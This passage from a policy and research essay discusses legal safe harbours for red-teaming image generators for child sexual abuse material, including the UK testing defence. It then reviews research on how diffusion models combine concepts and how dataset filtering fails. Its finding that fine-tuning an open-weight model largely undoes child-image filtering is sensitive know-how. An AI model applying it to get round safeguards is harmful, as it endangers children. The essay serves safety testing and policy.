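Longpre and colleagues mainly address a different obstacle, the terms of service that discourage outside researchers from testing AI companies' products. They want companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. Such a promise would greatly help most kinds of testing, but a company cannot waive the criminal law on CSAM.

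Arkansas and some other states have written an exception for adversarial testing into their laws on possessing CSAM, but testers there must still obey the stricter federal statutes, which a state cannot waive. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes that states enable a safe harbor for good-faith CSAM prevention. This would also leave federal law in force, though testers would have one set of laws to worry about instead of two.

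Pressure for a federal law increased after users got sexualized images of children from xAI's chatbot Grok in December 2025. In a *New York Times* article, as summarized by Newser, Pfefferkorn called on Congress to hold immediate hearings and start work on a safe harbor.

### The British testing defense

Britain has gone further, though it has not finished. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows a Secretary of State, a senior government minister, to authorize testers and make regulations that give them a defense to certain offenses. Testers may investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it could be used to do so. The defense could therefore cover tests of both a specialized adapter found in circulation and an ordinary generator that a company is about to release.

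An earlier version of the bill allowed only tests that investigated CSA image generators. The Home Office broadened it in November 2025. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), it did so because companies could not test what their models could produce without breaking the law or taking a significant legal risk, so they could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a fix had worked.

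The offenses listed in section 112 include those on indecent photographs and prohibited images of children, and several on extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. They also include the new offense of making or adapting a CSA image generator. Regulations could therefore protect a tester who modifies an open-weight model to find out what an offender could do with it.

In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers say they may authorize AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. They may also authorize officials in the Home Office or other departments. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, describes the defense as narrow and voluntary in a letter to a Scottish parliamentary committee. Jones also explains in *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) that a single authority will apply the same criteria and safeguards across the United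 Kingdom.

The Act itself contains few of those safeguards. It leaves the conditions to the regulations or to the minister, who may set them for each authorisation. The regulations may provide for suspending or withdrawing an authorisation, for fees that recover the government's costs, and for fines if a tester breaks the conditions. The Home Office argues that AI changes too quickly for Parliament to set these details in the Act. Both Houses must approve the regulations in draft, but they have no vote on individual authorisations.

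The power to make regulations came into force on June 29, 2026, but ministers do not appear to have made any by early December 2026. Unless they have, no tester can yet rely on the defense. In August, the government's legislation website still listed the image-generator offense as prospective, meaning that it was not in force.

Once the defense takes effect, it will apply only to offenses under UK law. An American developer with a London office might obtain authorization there and still face prosecution in the United States if its American staff ran the same tests or received the images.

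### The images and the people who see them

Direct testing means making child abuse imagery on purpose, and some people will think that no government should permit this. The main reply is that an image of an invented child, which one tester sees and then deletes, does far less harm than images that offenders make and circulate. A tester can also stop after one success, which is enough to show that a model has the capacity. Measuring how often a model produces such images takes many more, so a regulator would have to decide whether the extra information justified making them.

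This reply is less convincing when a generated image resembles a real child, which a tester cannot rule out in advance. If the images leaked, the safety test would also become a new source of abuse imagery. The British government planned to convene a group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support any researchers the work affected emotionally, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

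That support matters because somebody has to judge the images. Software could do some of the sorting, but a person would have to check doubtful cases, and the British study of police classifiers described earlier suggests that there would be many. Inspecting a model without generating anything might reduce the number of images needed.

The testers may not be the well-supported specialists the government has in mind. The Pixel Envy blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* complains that AI companies often give red teaming to contractors in developing countries. If companies did the same with CSAM testing, those most exposed to the images could have the least access to psychological help. An authorization could prevent this by requiring the same welfare conditions for contractors as for staff, including a right to refuse the work.

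### Who would qualify

Mithani reports a fear that offenders would pose as safety workers to take advantage of a safe harbor. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors. This would exclude someone who claims, after an arrest, to have been doing research at home, but not an offender who gets a job at an AI company or sets one up for the purpose.

The British approach deals with impostors better because a minister approves testers before they begin. It still depends on how thoroughly officials vet applicants and whether anyone checks what testers do once approved. The Home Office acknowledges that an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety conditions, which is why it wanted the power to create an offence. The maximum penalty would be a fine, and the Act leaves the regulations to determine whether a tester who breaks a condition also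 loses the defence.

Strict rules to keep out impostors also exclude some honest testers. University researchers and volunteers who develop open-source models might not qualify under an employment rule, and small organizations might be unable to afford the fees or the secure facilities. Most direct testing could then fall to large developers checking their own products. That would be a serious weakness if every model needed a direct test, but less of one if a few authorized bodies used direct tests to find out which proxies work, since anyone could then use those proxies lawfully.

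Permission to test also doesn't make unwilling companies do it. The *Pixel Envy* post agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the testing defense but argued that testing should be mandatory. A government could hardly require direct tests while they remain a crime, so a testing defense would have to come first.

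### What direct tests would leave open

Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who presented the defence to the House of Lords, said that testing would let testers be "confident that models are safe to use" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Direct tests could not justify that much confidence, because a tester who fails to produce the target has tried only some of the possible inputs, just as with a proxy. A tester who does produce it has shown that the model can, without having to assume that a proxy resembles the target.

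Suppose authorised testers generate 3,000 images from a chosen set of prompts and none is illegal. If the true rate for those prompts were 1 in 1,000, this result would still occur about 5 percent of the time, so the testers could not comfortably rule that rate out. At that rate, someone who made 5,000 images would get about five illegal ones. Offenders would also look for prompts that work better than the ones the testers chose.

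The result of a direct test applies only to the version tested, not to later updates or to copies modified by other people, of which there can be many. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation found one anonymous web page that linked to specialized models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims. Authorized testers could examine such models once someone had found them, but testing the original model would not show what each of them could do.

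Comparing companies by their direct test results would also be hard. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* warns that a higher count of harmful outputs may only mean that a company tested more widely or became better at detecting them. A regulator that penalized high counts would give companies a reason to test less, even if every test were lawful.

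## Whether diffusion models combine concepts never seen together

All three views depend on how readily a generator combines concepts it learned separately. The bolder version of the ingredient test assumes this ability. Creţu and colleagues rely on it when they reason from eyeglasses to sexual conduct. Supporters of direct testing could manage with a few tests only if models combined concepts in a fairly regular way.

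Researchers have studied this question with colored shapes, furniture and handwritten digits. Some worked out mathematically what denoising allows, and others trained small networks and examined the resulting images.

### Adding two concepts

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, observed that generators made more mistakes as descriptions grew more complex. They suspected that too much information had to fit into a fixed set of numbers. To address this, they ran a diffusion model separately for each concept and added up the results. Researchers now often start from the calculation behind this method when explaining how a model might draw something new.

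Let *x* be an image, and let *a* and *b* be two concepts, say "contains a couch" and "contains a painting". Write *p*(*x*) for the probability of the image among all the training pictures, *p*(*x* | *a*) for its probability among pictures with a couch, and *p*(*x* | *a*, *b*) for its probability among pictures with both. Bayes' rule, which turns one conditional probability into another, gives

*p*(*x* | *a*, *b*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*a*, *b* | *x*) / *p*(*a*, *b*)

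Now suppose that the two concepts are independent given the image. This means that someone who already has the image learns nothing about the painting from hearing that there is a couch, so *p*(*a*, *b* | *x*) equals *p*(*a* | *x*) · *p*(*b* | *x*). Applying Bayes' rule to each of these factors and taking logarithms gives

log *p*(*x* | *a*, *b*) = log *p*(*x* | *a*) + log *p*(*x* | *b*) − log *p*(*x*) + *C*

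The first term on the right is large for images typical of rooms with couches, and the second for images typical of rooms with paintings. Both include how common the image is overall, so the third term is subtracted to avoid counting that twice. The constant *C* depends on how often the two concepts occur, separately and together, and is the same for every image.

A diffusion model does not store these probabilities. But its noise estimate, apart from a change of sign and scale, points to the small change in the picture that would raise the log probability fastest. *C* has no effect on that direction, so the equation becomes a rule for adding noise estimates:

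*ε*(both) = *ε*(no prompt) + [*ε*(*a*) − *ε*(no prompt)] + [*ε*(*b*) − *ε*(no prompt)]

Each bracket is the difference that one concept makes to the estimate. With a single bracket and a multiplier, the formula is the usual way of strengthening a prompt.

Suppose the training data consists of 100 pictures of rooms:

| Room | Pictures | Share of couch pictures | Share of painting pictures | Share of all pictures |
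|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither object | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Couch only | 30 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Painting only | 20 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Both objects | 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

For each row, the formula multiplies the couch share by the painting share and divides by the share of all pictures. The first three rows each contain a zero, so their results are zero. The last row gives 0.25 × 0.33 / 0.10, or about 0.83, and the constant, which amounts to a factor of 1.2 here, raises this to 1. The formula therefore puts all the probability on rooms with both objects, as it should.

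### When the combination is missing from the data

If someone deletes the ten pictures that show both objects, the last row also fills with zeros, leaving nothing for the formula to select. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* that, in general, the formula taken literally can select only combinations that were in the training data.

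Generators still sometimes draw such combinations, and Bradley and colleagues explain how this could happen. They start from an empty room instead of the average training picture, and treat each concept as a change to that room. If a couch alters only pixels near the floor, a painting alters only pixels on the wall, and the two regions vary independently, then adding both changes gives a room with both objects. They prove that this works whenever the concepts divide up the pixels this way and the noise estimates are exact.

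They tried it on simple rendered scenes of geometric objects. The models had learned to draw one object at a given location, and the researchers added the estimates for up to nine locations. When they started from an empty scene, several objects appeared in the right places, though the results worsened as the number grew, partly because objects shadowed or hid one another. When they started from the average training picture instead, the method failed, often producing no objects at all, although the models had learned the same concepts.

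This also helps to explain why Liu and colleagues got good results when they started from the average picture. Their method was 24.02% more accurate than the best rival at composing three objects in chosen positions. Their training scenes contained up to five objects each, though the label gave the position of only one. Bradley and colleagues argue that an average over such cluttered scenes behaves much like a neutral background. The model had also been trained on scenes with several objects, so the combinations were less new than they seemed.

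Many concepts, such as "oil painting", affect the whole picture instead of occupying their own pixels. Bradley and colleagues prove that the sum still describes the right combination if the concepts separate in some other description of the image, such as one that lists style and content separately, even if nobody knows what that description is. They cannot guarantee that ordinary denoising will reach the right pictures. In one experiment, yellow objects combined with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or gray ones. Yellow differed from the gray background mainly in one of the three color channels, and it combined only with colors that left that channel roughly unchanged.

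They also tried the method on SDXL, a widely used generator. "Dog" and "red hat" combined well. "Dog" and "horse" produced an odd result, because both determine the picture's subject.

### Errors from noise and from unfamiliar pictures

Adding the estimates is only approximately right, even for concepts that occur together in the training data. A clear photograph of a room shows whether it contains a couch and whether it contains a painting, so knowing about one doesn't help in judging the other. When the picture is almost pure noise, the only guide is the training data. In the table above, 40 percent of rooms have a couch and 30 percent have a painting. If the two were independent, 12 percent of rooms would have both, but only 10 percent do. The difference is small here but can be large for objects that usually appear together or compete for the same space.

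A further error comes from learning, because a network estimates noise poorly in kinds of pictures it has rarely seen, such as new combinations. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, separated the two errors using generated pictures of rooms. When the training data included plenty of rooms with both objects in a pair, the model mostly combined a couch and a painting correctly but frequently failed with a couch and a coffee table, which both stand on the floor. When rooms with both objects made up less than 2 percent of each training group, the couch or the painting often appeared without the other. In the samples shown, the couch and the coffee table never appeared together, and the pictures were badly warped.

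An existing technique generates many candidates in parallel and favors the better ones to correct error caused by noise. It helped when the combination was common in the training data, but did harm when the combination was rare because it amplified the network's own mistakes. In a simple two-dimensional version of the problem, the technique increased the distance to the correct answer from 0.39 to 2.82. With exact estimates in place of learned ones, the distance stayed near 0.11 throughout.

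Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in some such cases no method applied only at generation time can efficiently produce the combination. The conjecture covers only models with ordinary training and no special provision for combining concepts. They suggest that generators that work on a compressed version of the image, as many current ones do, may do better. They also found that one network trained on all the concepts combined them more accurately than separate networks trained on one concept each. This mildly supports the ingredient argument, which concerns a single model.

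### Learning to draw a small blue triangle

In all these experiments, software adds the estimates together while generating the picture. With an ordinary prompt, the network makes one estimate for the whole prompt, so it must have learned during training how to combine the concepts.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained a network on pictures of single shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, giving eight combinations. The 5,000 training pictures contained only four of these: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The researchers specified each property with a code instead of text, so a text encoder could not have caused any failure.

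The network first learned to draw the four kinds in its training data. By around the 20th pass through the data, it could draw unseen kinds that differ in one property from something it had seen, such as a large blue triangle. It began to draw the small blue triangle, which differs in two properties from everything in the training data, at around the 40th pass. With enough training, it combined the properties perfectly. Okawa and colleagues believe nobody had shown this before, even with synthetic pictures.

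The researchers used three classifiers to estimate the probability that each picture's shape, color and size were correct, then multiplied the three probabilities to get a score. Three probabilities of 0.5 give a product of 0.125, and three of 0.9 give 0.73. As the probabilities improve, their average would rise gradually from 0.5 to 0.9, while the product stays low for a long time and then climbs quickly. Color kept the score low in the experiment. The network had rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass but kept drawing things red, the more common color, until about the tenth, and it got the color of the small blue triangle right only near the end.

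A simple model shows why this looks sudden. Suppose that at each training step a network has probability *p* of acquiring any given ability, and that it never loses one. The chance that it has acquired all of *n* abilities after *t* steps is then

*P* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.01, the network needs 230 steps for a 90 percent chance of having one ability, 335 for three and 454 for ten. Acquiring ten times as many abilities only about doubles the training time, so a model that learns many separate things may begin to combine them in quick succession.

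The suddenness is partly due to the scoring, since any product of three rising numbers behaves this way. It is also real, because a picture with only two of the three properties is not a small blue triangle. A modest improvement in the weakest ability can turn rare successes into frequent ones.

However, multiplying the results of an ingredient test does not reliably predict how well a network will draw the combination. The test measures each ability separately, and a network can be excellent at both and still lose one of them in a new pairing. Okawa and colleagues' three figures, by contrast, all describe pictures that the network drew when they requested the combination. Even for a single set of pictures, multiplying gives the exact share with everything right only if the errors are independent. If 90 percent of the pictures have the right shape, 90 percent the right color and 90 percent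 the right size, the share with all three right can be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent.

### What the training data has to contain

A model's success with an unseen combination depends heavily on which other combinations it has seen. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reported the most systematic test of this in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They trained small networks on simple renderings, controlling size, position, rotation, count, color and shape. For a given pair of these properties, they trained the network on a quarter, half or three quarters of the possible combinations and tested it on the rest. Each individual value appeared in training, so only the pairings were new.

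With color and shape, they also kept the total number of pictures fixed. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose when the data covered more combinations, even with fewer pictures of each. Adding pictures of the same combinations did not consistently raise it. Accuracy seems to depend on how many colors each shape has appeared in. When that number averaged two, accuracy was near 40 percent. At four it ranged from 59 to 100 percent, and at six or more it was always 100 percent.

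Other pairs were less predictable. The table gives the share of pictures of new combinations in which each property was correct. All these networks scored 100 percent on combinations from the training data.

| Pair | A quarter of combinations seen | Half seen | Three quarters seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color and shape | Color 95%, shape 93% | Color 96%, shape 98% | Both 100% |
| Color and count | Color 80%, count 38% | Color 96%, count 38% | Color 100%, count 97% |
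| Position and shape | Position 98%, shape 13% | Position 100%, shape 55% | Both 100% |
| Size and shape | Size 26%, shape 34% | Size 51%, shape 83% | Size 72%, shape 94% |
| Shape and count | Shape 13%, count 70% | Shape 14%, count 84% | Shape 10%, count 46% |

Shape and count are the clearest counterexample to the ingredient argument. The network was trained on three quarters of the possible combinations and handled both properties perfectly in those, but it got the shape right in only a tenth of the new ones. Some of these failures may come from the scoring, because the software treated touching objects as one and most of the pictures showed objects that touched. Whatever the cause, a tester who used results for color and shape to predict those for shape and count would have been badly wrong.

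Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, ran similar tests with several objects in a scene. They too found that accuracy on unseen combinations fell as they removed more combinations from the training data. The networks did best with the colors of two objects, less well with counts and worst with relative positions. They tended to confuse similar colors and to miscount by one, but their position errors followed no clear pattern. Unlike Sethi and colleagues, Jeong and colleagues found that larger training sets gave limited help with unseen combinations, so the amount of data may matter more in complicated scenes.

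In another of their experiments, the networks had to draw two different objects that had never appeared together, such as everyday items of various sizes. They often drew only one, which differs from getting a color wrong because a requested concept is missing altogether. Large generators also fail this way. Jeong and colleagues say they often exceed 80 percent accuracy on tests with one object and fall below 50 percent on tests with several.

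Some training sets lead a network to link two properties. In a variant of Okawa and colleagues' experiment, every small object in the data was a triangle. When asked for small circles, the network drew small triangles. Further training didn't fix this. Adding large blue triangles had no effect, and adding small circles made the network forget much of what it had learned. The network was very small, and experiments by Creţu and colleagues show that fine-tuning can teach larger models new concepts, so the finding is weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve.

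Captions can have the same effect as the pictures. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) describe a leading generator that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. People seldom write "red strawberry", so a model gets little training in separating the color from the fruit. Park and colleagues reproduced this with shapes by deleting the word "red" from the labels of red triangles. As they deleted it from more labels, the triangles the network drew when asked for blue ones turned purple and then red.

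A concept may also be too rare to learn. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of pictures of one kind from 0 to 300. The network learned to change the color of a shape after about ten examples, but it learned to change one shape into another only once the number passed a higher threshold. They suggest that a developer who wants to keep a model from learning a harmful concept may not need a perfect filter, as long as the number of examples it misses stays below the threshold. A developer could not easily use this result, because the threshold differed between two properties of the same simple drawings and the experiment gives no way to predict it for photographs. The preliminary filtering results that Redmiles described are another reason for caution.

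Diffusion models can combine familiar values in new ways more easily than they can produce a value outside the range they have seen. Sethi and colleagues' networks learned to draw circles with a radius between 5 and 20 pixels, and could extend that range by only about 4 pixels at the top and 2 at the bottom. An unfamiliar value can also make other parts of the image less accurate. In a network that had learned four properties, requesting an unfamiliar position cut the accuracy of the shape from 100 to 32 percent, although the shape was familiar. The color was always correct. It is not always obvious whether a combination contains only familiar values, because two concepts can change each other's appearance when combined.

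### Longer requests

Ordinary prompts often ask for more than two things. For the benchmark *ConceptMix* (2024), Wu, Yu and colleagues used a language model to write prompts that combined a randomly chosen object with other concepts, such as a color, texture or style. They also used a language model to check the resulting pictures, and a picture passed only if every concept was right. With three concepts added to the object, several models succeeded less than 25 percent of the time, and with four, less than 10 percent. DALL·E 3, then the leading model, did poorly with five.

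Newer generators outperform these models, but errors still compound as a prompt adds concepts. A model that gets each of four concepts right 70 percent of the time, independently, gets all four right 24 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to LAION, a large public collection of captioned pictures whose captions rarely combine an object with more than three other concepts.

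Proxy tests usually involve only two concepts, so the decline matters mainly for the more complex proxies that Creţu and colleagues considered. A model may fail those for reasons unrelated to the pair of concepts being tested.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Most of these failures followed ordinary requests, which may not bring out every ability a model has. Park and colleagues showed this by training on large red, large blue and small red circles, then testing for small blue ones at intervals during training. In some of the five runs, ordinary requests began to work reliably after about 8,000 training steps, and in others they never did. When the researchers directly altered the network's internal signals, or exaggerated the color in the request, all five runs produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps.

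These methods seem to have revealed the ability rather than supplied it, because neither worked before about 6,000 steps and both began to work at about the same point in every run. The researchers also took the component that processes requests from a fully trained network and put it into earlier versions of the same network. Ordinary requests then succeeded in versions from about the point where the other methods began to work. The network seems to have first learned to combine size and color, and only later to connect that ability to the request.

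Park and colleagues describe this as a gap between competence and performance, similar to Kale and colleagues' distinction between capability and propensity. The gap may not close with more training. In a test with photographs of faces, ordinary requests still did not produce one unseen combination after two million training steps, although changing the internal signals did.

In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to get trained models to generate combinations missing from their training data. In one test, the training pictures showed colored digits on colored backgrounds and lacked 40 of the 160 possible combinations. Starting from an example of a missing combination, the researchers identified parts of it that the model had already learned and reused them to generate more pictures of that combination.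 These pictures scored 63 on a 0-to-100 scale that rewards both realism and variety, while pictures based on the nearest combinations in the training data scored no more than 7. Results for faces were much weaker.

The method starts from an example picture, which supplies some of the information. The finding shows that a model can hold most of what it needs for a picture absent from its training data, but not that a prompt alone could produce these combinations.

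Both studies used far simpler pictures than commercial generators produce, and Park and colleagues say more work is needed to learn how their findings apply to real data. Even so, a combination that seems to be an exception to the ingredient argument may be an exception only when people use ordinary prompts.

### A tendency with known exceptions

On this evidence, models tend to combine concepts they learned separately, but there are known exceptions. A model will probably manage a new pair if the concepts affect different aspects of the picture, if each has appeared alongside a variety of other concepts, and if the captions named them separately. It is more likely to fail if the concepts compete for the same place or role, if one of them always appeared with some third property, or if the picture requires something outside the range of the training data.

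Developers are better placed than outsiders to check these conditions for a given pair of concepts, because counting how many different settings each concept appears in requires the training data and its captions. It is hard for anyone to check whether two concepts affect separate aspects of a picture, since they may be separate only in a description of the image that no one has written down. Bradley and colleagues do not claim that their assumptions hold exactly in practice.

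The largest generators probably combine concepts better than the small networks in most of these experiments. They learn from up to billions of pictures, which show common concepts alongside many others, and Sethi and colleagues' results suggest that such variety helps. But so much data also makes the ability hard to confirm. As Jeong and colleagues note, it is difficult to establish which combinations a real dataset contains, so a picture that looks like a new combination may closely resemble some in the training data. This uncertainty matters to a developer who hopes to prevent a combination by filtering, though not to someone who only wants to know what the model can produce. Filtering out examples of the combination would remove the ability from a model that relied on them, but not from one that can combine the concepts without them.

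## Experiments with harmless combinations

Two of the experiments mentioned earlier used pictures of people and tested combinations that are legal for anyone to generate. Kale and colleagues studied blond hair and glasses, and kept every example of the combination out of the training data. Creţu and colleagues studied children in glasses, using millions of ordinary web pictures from which they removed as many pictures of children as their software could find.

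### Blond hair and glasses

Kale and colleagues used CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs with labels for features such as hair color and glasses. They trained each model on 4,000 photographs of blond people without glasses and between 64 and 4,000 photographs of people who wore glasses and were not blond. The models used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that also turns noise into a picture in steps. Each model had 295 million parameters and produced images 128 pixels square, which is small by current standards.

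Kale and colleagues then generated pictures without explicitly asking for blond hair and glasses together. They gave the model either no request or the average of the numerical codes for the two groups, and reported whichever method produced the higher rate of blond people in glasses. With 750 photographs of people in glasses, that rate was about 0.1 percent of the outputs. With 1,000 photographs, it was 1.5 percent.

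So the models could produce a combination they had never seen, though they seldom did. Kale and colleagues call the fifteenfold rise a sharp threshold and note that Okawa and colleagues found one too. People in glasses made up 16 percent of the training data before the rise and 20 percent after it, so the rise does not simply reflect how common glasses were. The exact size of the rise is less certain, because a rate of 0.1 percent is one picture in a thousand, and a few detection errors could change that rate considerably.

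The result also depends on CelebA's labels. If some blond celebrities in glasses were labeled only as blond or only as wearing glasses, the models were trained on a few examples of the combination. But going from 750 to 1,000 photographs would have increased the number of such mistakes by about a third at most, so mislabeling does not easily explain the jump.

The threshold looks less like a safe limit in the steered version of the experiment, with black hair. The combination appeared in 9 percent of outputs with only 64 photographs of people in glasses, and in 27 percent with 250.

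Kale and colleagues conclude that partly cleaning a dataset may work, but that nearly all the relevant pictures would have to be removed, since leaving 64 still allowed the combination about a tenth of the time. They do not know how the threshold changes in larger models. The experiment also does not establish whether the number of remaining pictures matters or their share of the training data. Sixty-four pictures were 1.6 percent of the data here but would be a tiny share of a commercial dataset.

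Park and colleagues got their weaker result on faces using the same collection of celebrity photographs. The two findings are compatible because Park and colleagues tested whether the network had mastered the combination, while Kale and colleagues counted how often it appeared at all.

Based on the evidence from simple shapes, hair color and glasses should also be easier for a model to combine than most pairs. They mostly occupy different parts of the picture, and neither changes the other's appearance much.

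### Finding the children in a training set

A developer who wants to remove children from a dataset of millions of pictures needs software to find them. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 methods. Some estimated the ages of faces, some answered questions about the picture, and others used only the caption. The researchers counted any depiction of a person under 18 as a child, including drawings and pictures that show only part of the body, because a model could learn a child's shape from a sculpture, for example.

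The researchers used two public collections of captioned pictures. CC3M contains web pictures whose captions its makers had cleaned up, and the researchers could download 2.3 million of them. LAION-Face, from which they downloaded 34.3 million pictures, has messier captions and contains only pictures in which software had detected a human face. They scored the detectors on hand-labeled samples of 10,000 pictures from CC3M and 2,000 from LAION-Face.

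Captions alone missed many of the children in the CC3M sample. Searching them for the words "child" and "children" found only about 11 percent of the children, and a language model that read the captions found 59 percent. The best method that used only the picture found 88 percent, and the best method overall, which used both picture and caption, found 94 percent. On LAION-Face, the best method found 92 percent.

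The best method for CC3M had a high detection rate, but it also flagged 35 percent of the sample pictures that contained no child, so about two thirds of the pictures it flagged were mistakes. Creţu and colleagues also estimate that labeling about two billion pictures one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. A company can divide the work among many machines, but it has to pay for them.

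The most accurate method was too expensive to run on all of LAION-Face, so the researchers used one that found 87 percent of the children in that collection. Their filters removed about 27 percent of each collection, although only about 7 percent of the pictures in CC3M and 12 percent in LAION-Face showed a child. Even so, they estimate that at least 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M (roughly 0.6 percent of the filtered collection) and about 519,000 in LAION-Face (roughly 2 percent).

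### Children wearing glasses

Creţu and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models the same way, down to the order of the pictures and the random noise. Like most developers, they trained only the denoising network from scratch and reused an existing text encoder. The filter removed pictures of children from the training data, but the text encoder retained what it had already learned about words for children.

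The researchers then tried to generate pictures of a child wearing glasses. In some tests they wrote the prompts themselves, and in others they used software that refined a prompt automatically. They generated 2,400 pictures and recruited 1,135 people online to judge them. Each person saw 12 pictures, all made by the same method so that nobody could compare methods, and at least three people judged each picture.

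The table gives the number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and the child's age as the raters perceived it. "Baseline" is the number of attempts for the unfiltered model.

| Model and prompts | Attempts, CC3M | Attempts, LAION-Face | Mean age, CC3M | Mean age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, written by hand | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, written by hand | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
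| Filtered, refined by software | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered then fine-tuned, written by hand | Baseline + 1 | Baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, an article from Creţu's research institute, Koltermann (2026) reports that filtering required up to about ten extra attempts, which implies a baseline of about two. Filtering did have a clear effect. With the handwritten prompts, raters' confidence that an image showed a child in glasses fell by more than two points on the seven-point scale.

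Creţu and colleagues take the lower numbers for LAION-Face as confirmation that larger datasets make children easier to generate, which would be a concern with commercial models trained on billions of pictures. They may be right, but two differences besides size could also have made children easier to generate. The filter used on LAION-Face missed twice as large a share of the children, and every picture in that collection contains a face.

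### The change in age

The people in the filtered models' pictures of children looked much older. After adjusting for differences in style and quality, the researchers estimated the increase at 7.9 years for CC3M and 7.3 years for LAION-Face with manually written prompts. Automatically refined prompts reduced it to about 6.5 years for both.

The experiment does not establish the cause. Teenagers look more like adults than toddlers do, so detectors probably miss them more often, and the children left in the data would then be older on average. The network may also have seen so few young children that it filled the gap with features it had learned from young adults. Better detection of teenagers would help if the first explanation is right, but the second would apply even if the filter missed no children.

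A 15-year-old is still a child in law, so the filter has still failed despite the change in age. But the change might affect how offenders use a model, since research suggests that they differ in the ages they look for, and some US states increase penalties when the child is younger. Creţu and colleagues measured age separately for these reasons.

The change also makes the number of attempts less certain. People disagree more about whether someone is 17 or 19 than about whether they are 7 or 19, so requiring more confidence from the raters would probably have raised the number of attempts more for the filtered models than for the unfiltered ones. That might weaken the conclusion that a few attempts are enough, but the researchers would still have found that the filtered models could depict children.

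In some conditions, pictures from filtered models were also more likely to look like artworks or dolls than like photographs of people. This effect was less consistent than the change in age, and the researchers found no significant difference for many kinds of request.

### Undoing the filter

Fine-tuning nearly erased the difference in difficulty between the filtered and unfiltered models. Creţu and colleagues trained the filtered models further on ordinary pictures of children, without selecting for glasses. They reasoned that a model would already be able to depict glasses, just as an offender's model would already be able to depict nudity. Afterward, the CC3M model needed one more attempt than the unfiltered model, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts.

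Fine-tuning only partly reversed the filter's effect on age. After the same statistical adjustment, children in the fine-tuned models' pictures looked older than those in the unfiltered models' pictures, by 2.6 years for CC3M and 3.3 years for LAION-Face. Raters were also slightly less confident about the fine-tuned models' pictures. The researchers concluded that filtering gives open-weight models no protection, which is fair as a description of how hard the filter is to undo, though a few traces of it remained.

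The researchers also adapted filtered and unfiltered models to depict three child actors who became famous after the training pictures were collected. Filtering made no significant difference to whether the results showed a child in glasses or resembled the actor. The comparison used only 120 pictures and five raters from the research team, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

This part of the study also shows that a harmless combination can raise its own ethical problems. The researchers did not publish the pictures or send them to outside raters, because the children had not consented, and they planned to delete the models. They had taken the training photographs from the actors' public social media profiles. In retrospect, they wondered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs, and write that asking the children and their parents would have been ideal.

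### How many examples remained

The results on children in glasses may not show whether models can combine concepts they never saw together. The filter left thousands of children in the data, and some of them may have worn glasses. If one in fifty did, the filtered CC3M would have contained about 200 examples of children in glasses, and the filtered LAION-Face about 10,000. A model trained on either dataset could have learned the combination directly.

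The same problem affects the fine-tuning test. The researchers chose its pictures at random from those that several detectors had each classified as showing a child, so a few of those children may have worn glasses too.

The study is better evidence of how well filtering works in practice. A developer who runs the best affordable detector over a large dataset will end up with a model much like these, trained on a few pictures of children that the detector missed. The results suggest that such a model will still depict children, whether by combining concepts or by imitating the leftover pictures.

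Whether the models learned from leftover examples or combined the concepts themselves matters to a developer deciding whether to invest in a better detector. Removing more of the leftover examples should help if the models depended on them. But if the models combined the concepts, removing more children in glasses would achieve little unless the filter also removed nearly all the other children. The celebrity experiment isolates combination much better because its training set excluded the pair by design, but its models were small and its faces were adult. Mai and colleagues' doubt about whether proxy findings carry over to real abuse imagery applies to both experiments.

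### A character newer than the model

To find out what a perfect filter would do, Creţu and colleagues looked for a concept that could not have been in a model's training data, even without filtering. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character released in November 2022, after the open model they used had been trained.

The researchers prompted the model with the character's name and 20 written descriptions, generating five pictures for each prompt, and none showed the character. About a hundred failures do not prove that no prompt would work, but a model is unlikely to arrive at a cartoon character's very specific appearance by chance.

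Only after fine-tuning on pictures of Sprigatito could the model draw the character. It then drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures, according to one of the researchers, who checked them. The training data probably contained few or no examples of this combination, since pictures of the character seldom include glasses.

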